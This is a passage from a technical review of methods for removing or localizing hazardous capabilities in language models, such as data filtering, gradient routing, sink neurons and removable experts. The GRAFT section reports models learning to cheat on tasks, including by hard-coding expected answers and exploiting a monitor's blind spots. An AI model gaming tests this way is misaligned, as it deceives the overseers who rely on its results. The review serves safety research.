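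The largest filtered models scored around chance on two medical exams. Token filtering slightly lowered their biology scores and had no visible effect on their scores in other sciences. When a language model graded answers to common health questions, the token-filtered models scored at least ten times lower for correctness than the unfiltered model.

In the relearning tests at 1.8 billion parameters, undoing document filtering took only 1.5 times as much fine-tuning data as undoing RMU, while undoing the hiding of individual tokens took 13 times as much. This matters for localization because Roland and colleagues route whole documents, so GRAM has matched only the weaker kind of filtering. Cloud and colleagues routed individual tokens in their early experiments, but nobody has compared that with token filtering.

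### Why a 30-fold slowdown is not comparable with GRAM's ratios

Roland and colleagues' filtered 2-billion-parameter model had a compute ratio of 0.43 on removed domains, or a slowdown of only 2.3 times. Rathi and Radford's document filter seems to have worked 13 times as well in a model of about the same size, but most of the difference probably comes from what each team removed and how it measured the effect.

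The compute ratio's baseline is an unfinished model of the same size, while Rathi and Radford's is a smaller, finished model. The smaller model needs less compute to reach the same loss, so their method gives a bigger slowdown. According to the loss formula from the Chinchilla study, a 1.8-billion-parameter model a tenth of the way through its run does about as well as a finished model trained with one-eighteenth of the full run's compute. The choice of measure might therefore account for a factor of about two.

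The two studies differ more in their forget data. Rathi and Radford's classifier flagged 18% of all documents as medical. They defined medicine to include human physiology, immunology and virology as well as diagnosis and treatment, and they removed this material from a training set made up entirely of web pages. Roland and colleagues' filtered models could still learn the basics of computer security from web pages, whereas Rathi and Radford's had little left to learn medicine from.

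A developer trying to remove virology would be somewhere between these two cases. Virology is rare, as in the GRAM experiments, but the developer would search all of the training text for it. GRAM's modest ratios may therefore understate what localization could do with broader labels. The 30-fold figure can't be used as a forecast either, because it comes from a much more common subject.

### What happens when the labels are wrong

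Rathi and Radford's token classifier labeled 11% of tokens differently from their reference labels. To see how much errors matter, they flipped additional labels at random, in both directions, and trained models of up to 521 million parameters. A few extra errors made filtering much less effective, and further errors made less and less difference.

They also found that setting the classifier to remove far more text partly solves the problem. Even a poor classifier removes a larger share of the medical text than of the rest, and a large enough model can learn the other subjects from what remains. With enough compute, these aggressive filters came closer to the best trade-off between medical and general loss, but they also made the models worse on all subjects.

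The trend could also reverse. Rathi and Radford warn that a sufficiently capable model might learn a dangerous skill from the few samples that the filter misses. Absorption would be most valuable in that case, and localization could do better than filtering studies suggest.

Anthropic's filtering experiment is a useful warning about how researchers judge labels. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) used classifiers to find text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They tested the classifiers on documents written by a language model. The best classifier, a large model given written instructions, had an F1 score (a combination of precision and recall) of 0.96. A much smaller fine-tuned model scored 0.94.

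The large model was too expensive to run on all the pretraining data, so the researchers tried using it to recheck documents the small one had flagged. Models trained on the resulting data did slightly *better* on hazardous questions than models trained on unfiltered data. Chen and colleagues suspect this happened because real pretraining documents differ too much from the synthetic ones. A high score on test documents is evidently a poor predictor of how well a filter, or a localized run with the same labels, will work.

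The small classifier alone did better. In a model whose size Anthropic describes only as "medium", filtering with it lowered accuracy on WMDP from 33.7% to 30.8%, with no significant loss on the harmless tests. Chance is 25%, so filtering removed a third of the model's advantage over guessing. The unfiltered model scored so low that this is weak evidence about a capable model. Chen and colleagues did not test fine-tuning.

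### What developers say they do

Companies filter the training data of deployed models but publish few details. OpenAI's model card for its 2025 open-weight model, quoted in Fortune (2025), describes filtering the pretraining data for harmful content, "especially around hazardous biosecurity knowledge". The GPT-5 system card (2025) mentions "rigorous filtering" to maintain data quality and reduce potential risks, and OpenAI used the same wording for GPT-5.6 in 2026. Its card for GPT-6 Astra attributes better alignment partly to the composition of the pretraining data, but improving alignment is a different purpose from removing knowledge.

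Anthropic says the data filtering for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, released in 2026, includes "deduplication and classification". The two share the same parameters. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), Fable 5, the public version, has extra safeguards against misuse in biology and cybersecurity, and Anthropic took the same approach with version 5.1. For biology, a classifier blocks hazardous and dual-use requests. Anthropic thus already gives different users different access by restricting what a single model may do, without removing anything from its parameters.

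These statements describe practice and don't measure its effect. The closest thing to a measurement comes from the testing organization SecureBio, which tested OpenAI models with the company's filters for biology requests switched off. SecureBio (2026) found that GPT-5.5 outscored every human expert on tests of biosecurity-relevant knowledge. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) found that GPT-5.6 Sol then did better than any earlier model on several benchmarks.

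OpenAI's filtering left its models with a great deal of dual-use biology knowledge. OpenAI may have removed only a narrow set of documents and kept most virology on purpose, so this doesn't show that filtering fails at frontier scale. Nobody outside the company can compare these models with unfiltered versions.

### When general biology teaches virology

Filtering and localization both train the general parameters on general data. If ordinary biology provides most of what a model needs for dangerous virology, even perfect labels and routing will not remove the ability. AE Studio's *CBRN risk mitigation with Anthropic*, a newsletter from the company that developed GRAM, acknowledges that teaching a model biology inevitably involves some virology.

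Several results suggest that this overlap is substantial. Filtered models kept half their margin on the harder-to-guess WMDP questions, and Roland and colleagues' filtered models still predicted cybersecurity papers fairly well. Chen and colleagues found that overly aggressive filtering mainly harmed performance in chemistry and biology.

O'Brien and colleagues also tried to strengthen their filter with misinformation. They had a language model rewrite the hazardous papers with false advanced biology, then added these versions to the final phase of training. Surprisingly, the filtered models' scores rose on most tests. The researchers suspect that text resembling biology, even when false, helped the models exploit shortcuts in the questions. If so, WMDP partly measures familiarity with the field, which models can also gain from general biology text.

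Rathi and Radford's exam results are the best evidence on the other side. Medicine depends on biology at least as much as virology does, yet their filtered models fell to around chance on medical exams while losing little in biology. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered model also scored at chance when it was not shown the answer options. They propose that filtering works for precise facts found in a small share of documents and fails for general tendencies, such as toxic language, which a model can learn from almost any part of its training data.

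That distinction is plausible, but models this small can barely reason from general principles to a specialized conclusion. A frontier model might work out some of the missing virology from molecular biology, or find it with a search tool. Rathi and Radford expect that such a model would have to write out a lot of reasoning first, which would make misuse easier to detect. This would help only if a developer can monitor the model and the model reasons in visible text.

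A developer can reduce the overlap by removing more, for instance all of immunology and human physiology along with virology. With filtering, every user loses those subjects. With localization, the developer could put them in one module and leave it on for hospitals and vetted laboratories, but everyone else would get a model that is worse at ordinary medical questions.

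## Single demonstrations at one billion parameters and above

Filtering experiments set a rough limit on what localization could remove, but they don't test localization itself. A few projects have tested it in models above 1 billion parameters, by building removable parts into networks of up to 37 billion. Each project used its own method, data and tests, and most covered one or two model sizes.

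A single training run can show that localization is possible at that model's size. If a 10-billion-parameter model cleanly loses a capability when its developer deletes a block, no obstacle that appears below that size makes localization impossible. One large run can also reveal a failure that smaller models showed no sign of.

A single large run can't show a trend. In the GRAM series, the smallest model removed slightly less than filtering did, and the largest matched it. Training only the largest would have shown the match, but not that the gap had closed as size increased. A series shows the trend only over the sizes it covers, so it would miss a problem that starts in larger models. A large run is most useful when it tests a prediction from smaller ones, using the same method, forget data and measure. None of the projects below does this for the GRAM series or for the leakage trend.

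### A set of neurons for each source

In *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models*, Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2026) set out to delete single sources from a model, such as one newspaper article after a takedown request. Giving each of millions of sources its own module would be impractical, so sources share neurons in their models (NULLs).

Each MLP block has a shared backbone of neurons, which is active on all text, and a large pool of *sink* neurons, of which any one source uses a small, fixed subset. The training program chooses the subset by using the source's name, for instance an article's title, as the seed of a random number generator. The same title always gives the same subset. In simplified form, the block computes

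h = f(W₁x) ⊙ m(source)
y = W₂h

The mask m is a list with a 1 for every backbone neuron and for the source's own sinks, and a 0 for all other sinks. The symbol ⊙ means entry-by-entry multiplication. Training is otherwise normal, and every active neuron learns from every document. The developer makes the model forget a source by no longer applying that source's mask.

The main experiment used a 1-billion-parameter model and about 6 million Wikipedia articles, each with its own mask. Training made seven passes over the articles, for about 32 billion tokens in all. Each layer had 500 backbone neurons and 8,000 sinks, and each article used 100 of the sinks. Two articles therefore share 1.25 sinks on average, and each sink is used for about 75,000 articles.

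Nothing in the training rule stops the backbone from storing a fact that appears in only one article. Ghosal and colleagues argue that interference keeps it out, because updates from other articles gradually overwrite the fact. A rough calculation, which isn't from their paper, shows why this would affect the backbone more than the sinks:

share of the fact left = exp(−λn)

Here n is the number of other articles that have updated a neuron since the fact last appeared, and λ is the fraction of the stored fact that each update erases. Suppose λ is one in two million. A backbone neuron, which all 6 million articles update between two passes, keeps exp(−3), or 5%, of what it stored about the fact. A sink neuron, which only 75,000 of them update, keeps 96%. When training returns to the article, the sinks already predict the fact, so the backbone has little error to learn from, and what it stored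 earlier keeps fading.

This resembles absorption, but it needs better labels. Selective Gradient Masking leaves the forget block on for unlabelled text. But in a NULLs model, a document labelled with the wrong source turns on the wrong sinks, so the right ones can't absorb any of it. DEMix failed on unlabelled tree stories for much the same reason.

### Forgetting one article, or seven novels

To test the Wikipedia model, the researchers turned sentences from the articles into fill-in-the-blank questions and measured

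truth ratio = probability of the right answer / average probability of plausible wrong answers

with each probability adjusted for the answer's length. A ratio above 1 counts as recall. They took the measurement with an article's own sinks on, with those of the most similar other article on instead, and in a model retrained without the target articles.

With an article's sinks off, the model kept facts that also appeared in other articles and lost most of those that appeared only in that one. Most of the exceptions were facts that the retrained model could also predict. Two post-hoc unlearning methods damaged shared facts about as quickly as they removed the target. The retrained model plays the same role as the perfectly filtered model in the GRAM series, so the sink result is good evidence of removal at 1 billion parameters. It is also more informative than an average loss because it concerns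 particular facts.

This is the wrong kind of precision for removing a hazardous capability, though. The design is meant to preserve facts shared across sources, and a laboratory technique described in thirty papers is one of these. To remove virology, a developer would have to label all virology text as coming from one source.

In a second experiment, Ghosal and colleagues trained a 1-billion-parameter model on 3.8 billion tokens of web text and the seven Harry Potter novels. They sorted the web text into 5,000 topic clusters and treated the novels as another cluster. When they turned off the Harry Potter sinks, the model's loss on the novels and its truth ratio on 200 questions matched those of a model trained on the web text alone. Given the first words of the first novel, the model with its Harry Potter sinks off described a city council meeting. Prompts that an algorithm had optimized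 to extract passages worked no better on this model than on the web-only model.

In the relearning test, the researchers fine-tuned each model on part of the novels and tracked its loss on the rest. The NULLs model relearned at the same pace as the web-only model. Fine-tuning reversed negative preference optimization, a post-hoc method, in fewer than 10 steps. These results agree with the GRAM relearning results, but the target was easier because the novels have distinctive names and vocabulary and every page had the correct label.

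In these tests, "off" means that the program doesn't apply the mask. The sinks are still in the file, so if the parameters are released, anyone who knows the masking rule and the source's name can turn them back on. Ghosal and colleagues suggest setting a source's sinks to zero for permanent removal, but sources share sinks. With the Wikipedia settings, deleting 100 articles this way would erase about 72% of the pool (1 − (79/80)¹⁰⁰), along with much of what the model had learned from other articles. Deleting one large topic would do far less damage to what the model had learned from other sources.

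The overlap between masks also affects leakage. On a quarter of Wikipedia, the researchers kept the number of sinks per article fixed and shrank the pool of sinks, so articles shared more of them. The model then learned less from each article, and with an article's sinks turned off, it recalled slightly more of that article than the retrained model did. The interference account predicts both changes. Leakage stayed small at every setting.

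Increasing the number of sinks per article from 50 to 250 raised the average truth ratio with the sinks on from about 1 to 5.8, but did not consistently change the ratio with them off. The size of the removable part therefore seems to determine how much the model learns, not how well removal works. This is consistent with the localized Wikipedia model of Shilov and colleagues, whose small forget block learned little biology to begin with.

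NULLs models scored about the same as a standard transformer on general benchmarks. The researchers did not test any model much larger than 1 billion parameters. They also leave open how to fine-tune a NULLs model into an assistant without mixing the sources again.

### The predecessor: Memorization Sinks

The sink design comes from an earlier paper, *Memorization Sinks* (Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan, 2025), which had the narrower aim of letting a model learn from text repeated many times in its training data without being able to recite it. The researchers gave each sequence its own subset of sinks and deleted the whole pool after training.

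They first tried plain gradient masking in the style of Cloud and colleagues, training a 344-million-parameter model on children's stories, 100 of which appeared 128 times each. The repeated stories could update only the memorization neurons, and the other stories could update only the remaining, general neurons. The model learned slowly. Deleting the memorization neurons also made it worse at new stories, and this effect grew as training went on, because the general neurons had trained with the memorization neurons active and had come to depend on them.

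Ghosal and colleagues also prove, for a simple linear network, that the ablated model must differ from one that never trained on the repeated text. Their lower limit on the difference is proportional to

Nγ(1 − γ)^N

where N is the number of steps since the memorization neurons last changed and γ is the step size. This grows until N reaches about 1/γ and then shrinks, so the proof doesn't show that the damage keeps growing in a long run. Sinks avoid most of the problem because each one is off for most of the training. Selective Gradient Masking and GRAM get a similar benefit by training regularly without the removable block.

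The researchers also varied the size of the model trained on the children's stories. Deleting the sinks removed memorized text at every size, and it raised the loss on new stories less in larger models. The trend in this small scaling series is encouraging, but it concerns memorized text rather than a skill.

The larger tests used models of 360 million and 1.7 billion parameters, trained on 1 billion and 2 billion tokens of mostly web text with some repeated stories. Deleting the sinks closed at least half of the gap between the loss on repeated stories and the loss on new ones, so up to half of the measured memorization remained. In the small-scale setting, isolation still worked when 10% of the repetitions had the wrong identifier, but was much weaker at 50%.

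### Experts that a data owner can withdraw

In *FlexOlmo*, Shi, Bhagia and colleagues (2025) built the largest model in this group. It was designed to let organizations contribute to a language model without handing over their data. They began with a 7-billion-parameter model trained on 1 trillion tokens of public text. For each of seven other datasets, including news, code and mathematics, they copied the model's MLP blocks and trained the copy, called an expert, on 50 billion tokens of that dataset while keeping everything else frozen. The original blocks also contributed to the predictions during this training, so each expert learned to work alongside them.

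The finished model is a mixture of eight experts with 37 billion parameters in total. It uses four experts for each token, or about 20 billion parameters. A data owner who wants to leave can have their expert deleted, along with the entry the router uses to select it. When the researchers removed the news expert, the model got worse at writing news and changed little on other tasks.

They tested the public model alone, without any of the seven experts, but did not report scores for withdrawing each expert in turn.

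| Test | Public model alone | With all seven experts |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 8.2 | 48.5 |
| Programming | 1.1 | 17.2 |
| Writing poems | 47.8 | 62.2 |
| Scientific literature | 48.1 | 54.3 |
| Writing news | 76.0 | 80.7 |

The public model was nearly as good at news as the full model, even though the researchers had filtered news articles out of its training data. This wouldn't matter to a newspaper leaving the project, which only wanted its articles removed. But a developer trying to remove virology would fail if the model kept that much of its ability in that subject.

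Other experts can also supply the missing skill. The mathematics expert alone scored 15.8 on programming, close to the full model's 17.2, so removing the code expert might leave much of the programming ability in place.

The guarantee to data owners is also true by construction. Only the deleted part of the model trained on the withdrawn data, so deleting it removes the data's influence completely at any model size, just as deleting a LoRA adapter does. The 37-billion-parameter model shows that separately trained parts can work together at a fairly large scale, but not whether a network that learns everything at once would keep a capability in one place. Shi and colleagues also didn't try to restore a withdrawn skill by fine-tuning.

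### Routing cheating into an adapter

Ward and colleagues use gradient routing in models with 8 and 32 billion parameters, but only after pretraining. Their method, GRAFT, freezes a finished model and adds two small adapters, one of them removable, to every MLP block. When a monitor flags an attempt at a task as cheating, only the removable adapter learns from it; otherwise, both do. Together the adapters add about 0.7% to the size of the 8-billion-parameter model and 0.4% to the size of the larger one.

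The researchers removed a tendency to cheat that the model would otherwise have picked up in this later training. In the reinforcement learning experiments, at 135 million and 8 billion parameters, this usually included the kinds of cheating that the monitor always missed. The adapter seems to have learned a fairly general tendency to cheat. On a programming test that the 8-billion-parameter model hadn't trained on, the model cheated on 40% of problems with the adapter on, mostly by hard-coding the expected answers, which the training tasks had not allowed. With the adapter deleted, it cheated on 10%, about the same as before training. But the adapter had almost no effect in four of five variants whose prompts looked less like the training tasks.

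GRAFT's success can depend heavily on which cases the monitor misses. In one of the toy tasks, a 135-million-parameter model did sums and earned a bonus for adding filler words. GRAFT removed this cheating when the monitor missed three of the words but flagged "indeed", which appeared in most of the model's cheating before training. When the researchers had the monitor miss "indeed" and flag the other three instead, the trained model still cheated about 60% of the time. A virology classifier that missed the most common kind of hazardous document might fail in the same way.

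The 32-billion-parameter test used distillation, training one model on the recorded output of stronger ones. Half of the recordings, which were all of coding tasks, contained cheating. The researchers labelled a random fifth of the recordings with cheating, so the labels had no systematic errors. They then gave each model 99 new tasks and told it to cheat. The GRAFT model never cheated. An untrained model and one trained on perfectly filtered recordings each cheated on about 30% of the tasks, while two adapters trained without routing led to cheating on about 80%. Without the instruction to cheat, most methods scored about the same. Each result comes from a single training run.

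The score of zero does not show complete removal, because the frozen model underneath still had whatever ability the untrained model used to cheat. Since the GRAFT model cheated less than the untrained model, the remaining adapter must have changed its behavior. That is welcome if the aim is an honest assistant, but not enough if the aim is to remove knowledge of virology. Post-hoc methods already produce models that have such knowledge but do not use it, and fine-tuning can undo this.

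Adapters on a finished model also avoid the hardest part of localization, which is getting a removable block to learn its domain while the rest of the network is still learning English. During pretraining, missed documents from that domain can affect the general parameters before the block has specialized. A finished model already represents programs, tests and probably cheating, so an adapter only has to change how the model uses them. Deleting the adapter leaves in place everything the model learned in pretraining.

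### Moving hazardous biology out of a finished model

Some knowledge learned in pretraining can be moved into a removable part of the model afterward. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* applies its method, REX, to three mixture-of-experts models, including Qwen3.5 (35 billion parameters) and Gemma 4 (26 billion). It is the only work in this group that targets hazardous knowledge, and it measures the result with WMDP questions.

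In Qwen3.5, deleting the new experts lowered the biology score from 80.8% to 32.4%, close to chance, and lowered MMLU by about 3 points. But the researchers had also applied RMU, the post-hoc unlearning method, to the remaining parameters. In Intern-S2, the third model, RMU accounted for most of the drop. Deleting the new experts lowered its biology score from 79.4% to 64.3% before RMU was applied, and the score without them was 29.6% afterward. The deletion did remove something specific, since deleting the same number of randomly chosen original experts left the score at 78.9%.

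The removal partly survived later training. After 250 million tokens of general instruction data, the restricted Qwen3.5 scored 42.8% on biology, compared with 78.3% for a version treated only with RMU. But the new REX experts stayed in the model during this fine-tuning and were removed afterward, so they could absorb biology-related updates. The comparison therefore applies to a developer's later training, not to fine-tuning by an attacker who has only the restricted model. The instruction data also excluded the life sciences.

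### How the demonstrations compare

| Study | Parameters | What can be removed separately | Training stage | Labels | Main comparison | What was removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ghosal and colleagues, Wikipedia | 1 billion | One article | Pretraining | Article title | Retraining without the articles | Facts found in one article |
| Ghosal and colleagues, Harry Potter | 1 billion | One topic cluster | Pretraining | Cluster, known exactly for the novels | Training on web text alone | Knowledge of seven novels |
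| Ghosal and colleagues, Memorization Sinks | 360 million and 1.7 billion | The whole sink pool | Pretraining | Sequence identifier | Ordinary training, with and without repeats | Part of the memorized text |
| Shi and colleagues | 37 billion, 20 billion active | One owner's dataset | Continued pretraining of separate experts | Owner of the data | Full model and public model | The news expert |
| Ward and colleagues, reinforcement learning | 135 million and 8 billion | One kind of behavior | After pretraining | Monitor with blind spots | Penalties for detected cheating | Newly learned cheating |
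| Ward and colleagues, distillation | 32 billion | One kind of behavior | After pretraining | Random fifth of the cheating | Perfectly filtered recordings | Cheating on request |
| *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* | 26 and 35 billion, plus Intern-S2 | One hazardous domain | After pretraining | Document collection | Nine unlearning methods | Biology and cybersecurity knowledge |

The pretraining experiments used little compute for their parameter counts. By the 6ND rule, the 1.7-billion-parameter Memorization Sinks run took about 2 × 10¹⁹ operations, the same as GRAM's 400-million-parameter run, because it trained on barely one token per parameter. The Harry Potter run took about as many. The Wikipedia run took about 2 × 10²⁰, less than a tenth of the largest GRAM run. Only 600 of the 8,500 neurons in each of its MLP blocks were active on any one article. FlexOlmo's public model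 took about 4 × 10²², but that training finished before any removable expert existed.

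## The cost in compute and general ability

Localizing a capability adds slightly more computation to each training step and may slow the model's learning of general text. It also leaves the finished model with more parameters to store and requires engineers to build and maintain a more complicated training program. Published experiments have measured all of these effects except the added engineering work.

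### Extra operations and extra parameters

In the 800-million-parameter GRAM model, each module has 49 million parameters. One module is on for all forget text, which made up about 3% of the training batches, and for a fifth of the general text. By the 6ND rule, this raises the average number of operations per token by

0.23 × 49 / 800 ≈ 1.4%

Roland and colleagues shortened GRAM's training to match the ordinary model's total compute, but their published formula counts the modules only on forget text, which accounts for about 0.2 of the 1.4 percentage points. GRAM's compute ratios may therefore omit about 1% in compute.

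Selective Gradient Masking adds almost no operations, because its forget block consists of neurons and attention heads that the model would have had anyway.

Storage is a bigger overhead for GRAM. Its four modules increase the parameter count by 25% in the 800-million-parameter model and 28% in the 5-billion-parameter model, though this still takes far less storage than five separately filtered models. Much smaller modules might also work, since those in the half-labelled test were only an eighth as wide relative to an ordinary MLP. Nobody has tested how large a module would have to be in a frontier model.

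### Slower learning on general text

The Wikipedia model trained with Selective Gradient Masking ended with a slightly higher loss on general articles than an ordinary model. Shilov and colleagues report a slowdown of 6% in their introduction and 5% in their results, and the appendix that derives the number gives both. The gap between those two figures is too small to matter here.

They got the number by training ordinary models at four sizes, fitting a curve to the final losses, and using the curve to estimate how much compute an ordinary model would need to match the ablated model's loss. GRAM's compute ratio instead uses a partly trained model of the same size. For a slowdown this small, the two measures should nearly agree if training is compute-optimal, because a 5% cut in data then raises the loss about as much as a 5% cut in compute split between data and model size.

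The slowdown was much larger on subjects close to the forget domain. It was 38% on medicine, chemistry, and earth and environment, compared with 7% for the weak filter and 67% for the strict one. A hospital using a model without virology knowledge would probably notice this loss more than a 5% slowdown on history and geography.

The filtered models did better than the ordinary model on general articles, by the equivalent of 10% and 15% more compute, because they trained on those articles for more steps. This advantage would mostly disappear if the forget domain were a fraction of a percent of the training text.

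The slowdown also varies between experiments. In the experiment with English and Spanish stories, when 1% of the Spanish was missed, the localized model finished training with about the same English loss as the filtered model had 80% of the way through.

Roland and colleagues give general-text scores at seven sizes. The last column is filtering's score minus GRAM's.

| Parameters | GRAM | Filtering | Filtering plus adapters | Gap |
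|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 million | 0.921 | 0.927 | 0.907 | 0.006 |
| 100 million | 0.897 | 0.917 | 0.885 | 0.020 |
| 200 million | 0.900 | 0.912 | 0.880 | 0.012 |
| 400 million | 0.913 | 0.937 | 0.904 | 0.024 |
| 800 million | 0.960 | 0.991 | 0.948 | 0.031 |
| 2 billion | 0.943 | 0.969 | 0.934 | 0.026 |
| 5 billion | 0.957 | 0.977 | 0.942 | 0.020 |

GRAM's score rises by 0.036 from the smallest model to the largest, but this is within the variation between runs. At 800 million parameters, the 90% confidence interval for the mean of three GRAM runs is ±0.042. That implies a standard deviation of about 0.025 for a single run, so two runs that differ only in random seed would typically be about 0.03 apart. The two largest sizes had one run each. The gap between GRAM and filtering also shows no reliable trend.

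There is better evidence that GRAM performs worse than filtering, because it scores lower at all seven sizes. If the methods were equally good and the runs independent, this would happen by chance about once in 128 such series.

The sampling of the training data could alone explain the gap of 0.02, so routing may not be the cause. The researchers drew forget text at three or four times its share of the data, which meant training included about 2% less general text.

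### What the slowdown would cost a frontier developer

Suppose a frontier model had the same general-text ratio as the 5-billion-parameter GRAM model. Catching up with an ordinary model would then take

1 / 0.957 ≈ 1.045

times as much training, or 4.5% more. On a run of 5 × 10²⁶ operations, this is about 2.2 × 10²⁵ operations. A run that would have taken 100 days would take four or five days longer.

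If the loss falls as compute to the power −0.05, a plausible but invented exponent, a ratio of 0.957 corresponds to a loss only 0.2% higher. Small changes in the learning rate or the order of the data can easily change the loss by that much, so a single run at each model size is weak evidence about a compute penalty of a few percent.

### The anomaly at 5 billion parameters

The scores for virology, the domain that these models were meant to keep, contain one obvious outlier.

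| Parameters | GRAM | Filtering | Filtering plus adapters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 million | 0.939 | 0.902 | 0.900 |
| 100 million | 0.953 | 0.915 | 0.909 |
| 200 million | 0.956 | 0.931 | 0.932 |
| 400 million | 0.984 | 0.885 | 0.949 |
| 800 million | 0.985 | 0.907 | 0.951 |
| 2 billion | 1.018 | 0.962 | 0.972 |
| 5 billion | 1.506 | 1.006 | 1.048 |

A score of 1.506 means that the largest GRAM model predicted virology papers as well as an ordinary model would after 50% more training. This estimate comes from extending a curve beyond the end of the run. The jump comes from a change in the training software, combined with a setting that the researchers didn't adjust to match the change.

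The change concerned gradient accumulation, in which the program splits a batch of text too large for the processors' memory into micro-batches, adds up their gradients and then updates the parameters. In the GRAM runs below 5 billion parameters, all the micro-batches in one update had to contain the same kind of text, such as virology or general text, so the mix was right only when averaged over many updates.

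When training their 5-billion-parameter model, Roland and colleagues mixed several kinds of text in each update. If a module was not supposed to learn from a micro-batch, the program used a detached copy of its parameters, so the module still contributed to the prediction but no gradient reached the original parameters.

At smaller sizes, each GRAM update used only one kind of text. This lowered GRAM's virology scores, so the researchers sampled virology text three times as often. At 5 billion parameters, they switched to mixed updates but kept the oversampling. They now think that GRAM doesn't need oversampling with mixed updates, and that without it GRAM's virology score would have been close to filtering's. The oversampling also makes GRAM's lead over filtering at smaller sizes weak evidence that GRAM learns retained domains better.

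They also compared the two kinds of update directly at 200 million parameters, without oversampling and with one run per row.

| Model | Updates | General text | Retained domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Single-kind | 0.95 | 0.76 |
| Ordinary | Mixed | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| GRAM | Single-kind | 0.94 | 0.75 |
| GRAM | Mixed | 0.99 | 1.11 |
| Filtering plus adapters | Single-kind | 0.95 | 0.83 |
| Filtering plus adapters | Mixed | 0.94 | 0.90 |

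Mixing the updates raised GRAM's retained score by 0.36, while increasing the model's size from 50 million to 2 billion parameters raised it by only 0.08. On general text, changing the software made a difference of 0.05, more than the difference between the smallest and largest models in the series.

Roland and colleagues describe the effect as specific to GRAM, but the retained score of the ordinary model, which has no routing, also fell by 0.24 with single-kind updates. Much of the harm therefore seems to come from the uneven order of the text. GRAM's additional drop may occur because its modules also help predict general text, which could dilute what they learn about their own domains, though the researchers have not confirmed this. Their paper is also inconsistent about whether modules learn from general text. The main description says they do, while the appendix on accumulation says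 that general text updates only the general parameters.

The series is weaker evidence of how much localization slows learning because the ordinary reference model used mixed updates at every size, while GRAM, filtering and the adapters used them only at 5 billion parameters. Some of the apparent slowdown in the smaller models may therefore not come from localization, and the largest model differs from the others in software as well as size. The score of 0.99 in the 200-million-parameter test suggests that a well-built version might slow general learning by only about 1%, but this was a single run.

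### Trading isolation against shared learning

Some of the cost depends on how strictly the developer separates the domains. When Roland and colleagues let all of the forget data update the general parameters of their story model, instead of none, removal was weaker. But the score on general stories rose from 0.90 to 0.97, and the score on retained topics rose from 0.88 to 1.04.

The general score probably improves because the general parameters can learn from more text. It rose by 0.07 with four of the 48 topics removable, which is about 8% of the stories if topics are equally common. If this explanation is right, a frontier developer whose forget data is only 1% of the text would lose little general ability by using strict separation. But performance on the retained domains could still drop, because their modules would have to learn without help from the general parameters.

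Raising core robustness, the chance that a module helps to predict general text, also lowers the ablated model's general ability. With core robustness set to 0, the model scored 0.98 on general stories after ablation but only 0.87 with a module on. At moderate settings, it scored about 0.93 either way, so being able to switch a module on and off reduced the ablated model's score by about 0.05. A developer who planned to delete the modules permanently could avoid this loss by never training the general parameters with a module on.

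Customers with full access also lose some performance. Roland and colleagues found that the 800-million-parameter model scored 0.960 on general text with only the virology module on. With all four modules on, it scored 0.902 on general text and only 0.843 on Lisp. The adapters did worse, scoring 0.761 on general text. GRAM was never trained with all its modules on, so some training in that configuration might help.

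Adding modules does not seem to reduce general ability further. In the story model, the general score stayed at about 0.88 as the number of removable topics rose from 4 to 20, though the researchers kept the combined share of removable text at 20%.

Shilov and colleagues found a similar trade-off on Wikipedia. Their looser configuration removed less biology than either filter. It was 1% better than an ordinary model on general articles before ablation and 3% worse on related subjects.

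### Benchmark scores at 1 billion parameters

Ghosal and colleagues compared their natively unlearnable model with an ordinary transformer of the same size on four multiple-choice benchmarks. Their model averaged 56.0% and the ordinary transformer 55.5%, a difference well within the margin of error, so assigning neurons to sources did not visibly reduce accuracy.

However, the tests could easily have missed a small drop in general ability. The unlearnable model scored 53% on Winogrande and the ordinary one scored 51%, where guessing gives 50%. The reported standard deviation of the average is 1.3 percentage points, and a 5% difference in training compute would probably change the scores by less than that. A compute ratio based on loss would have been more sensitive, but the researchers didn't report one.

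### When the fivefold saving disappears

GRAM's compute saving is fivefold only because Roland and colleagues compared five versions of the model, and filtering requires a separate pretraining run for each. Anthropic considers such extra runs prohibitively expensive for frontier models.

Localization saves no compute for a developer who wants only one restricted model. Filtering takes one run, while localization takes one run plus any slowdown, so missing labels would be the only strong reason to choose localization. If the developer wants both a full and a restricted version, localization saves nearly half of the pretraining compute. Detachable adapters on a filtered model save the same amount, as long as customers need only one removable domain at a time.

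The calculation changes again if each version needs its own later training. Let P be the cost of pretraining, R the cost of later training, k the number of versions and c the slowdown from localization:

filtering = k(P + R)
localization = (1 + c)P + kR

With five versions and a slowdown of 4.5%, filtering takes 4.8 times as much compute as localization if later training takes no compute. The factor falls to 2.9 if later training takes a fifth as much compute as pretraining, and to 1.7 if it takes the same amount. The factor would stay close to five if the developer could do all the training once, on the complete model, and ablate it afterwards, so it is important to find out whether the separation persists through later training.

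### Problems that appear in a production system

GRAM has no learned router, unlike the mixture-of-experts architecture that many frontier models use. An earlier abstract by Roland and colleagues called GRAM a "gradient-routed mixture-of-experts", which can give the impression that they tested that architecture.

*Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* shows that a learned router requires several additions to training, at least when a developer converts a finished model. The training program prevents the router from choosing the removable experts for general text and adds two penalties to the loss. One keeps the removable experts' share of the routing weight high on hazardous text and low on general text. The other pushes their scores on general text too low for the router to select them.

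After this training, the removable experts' share of the routing weight on biology text rose from 17–27% to 65–76%. The original experts still received the rest.

The full procedure, including the final unlearning step, also reduced general ability. Removing biology lowered MMLU scores by 4.0 to 5.6 percentage points in the three models. Questions on biology and health make up 15% of that test but accounted for 57% to 75% of the drop. Subjects close to biology also declined most in the Wikipedia experiment. Removing cybersecurity lowered MMLU scores by only 0.9 to 2.4 points, but Gemma 4's score on school mathematics problems fell from 71.4% to 53.6%. It recovered most of that loss after general fine-tuning.

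Nobody appears to have localized a capability while pretraining a mixture of experts from scratch. One likely difficulty is that developers usually train the router to spread tokens evenly across the experts, while an expert reserved for virology should be idle almost all the time.

The published 800-million-parameter GRAM runs used eight processors, each with a complete copy of the model. Frontier developers use many thousands and split the model among them. With that setup, a module that is used in only a small fraction of the work could leave some processors waiting for others. This is conjecture, but the accumulation problem shows that a routine decision about how to group text can do more harm than the routing itself.

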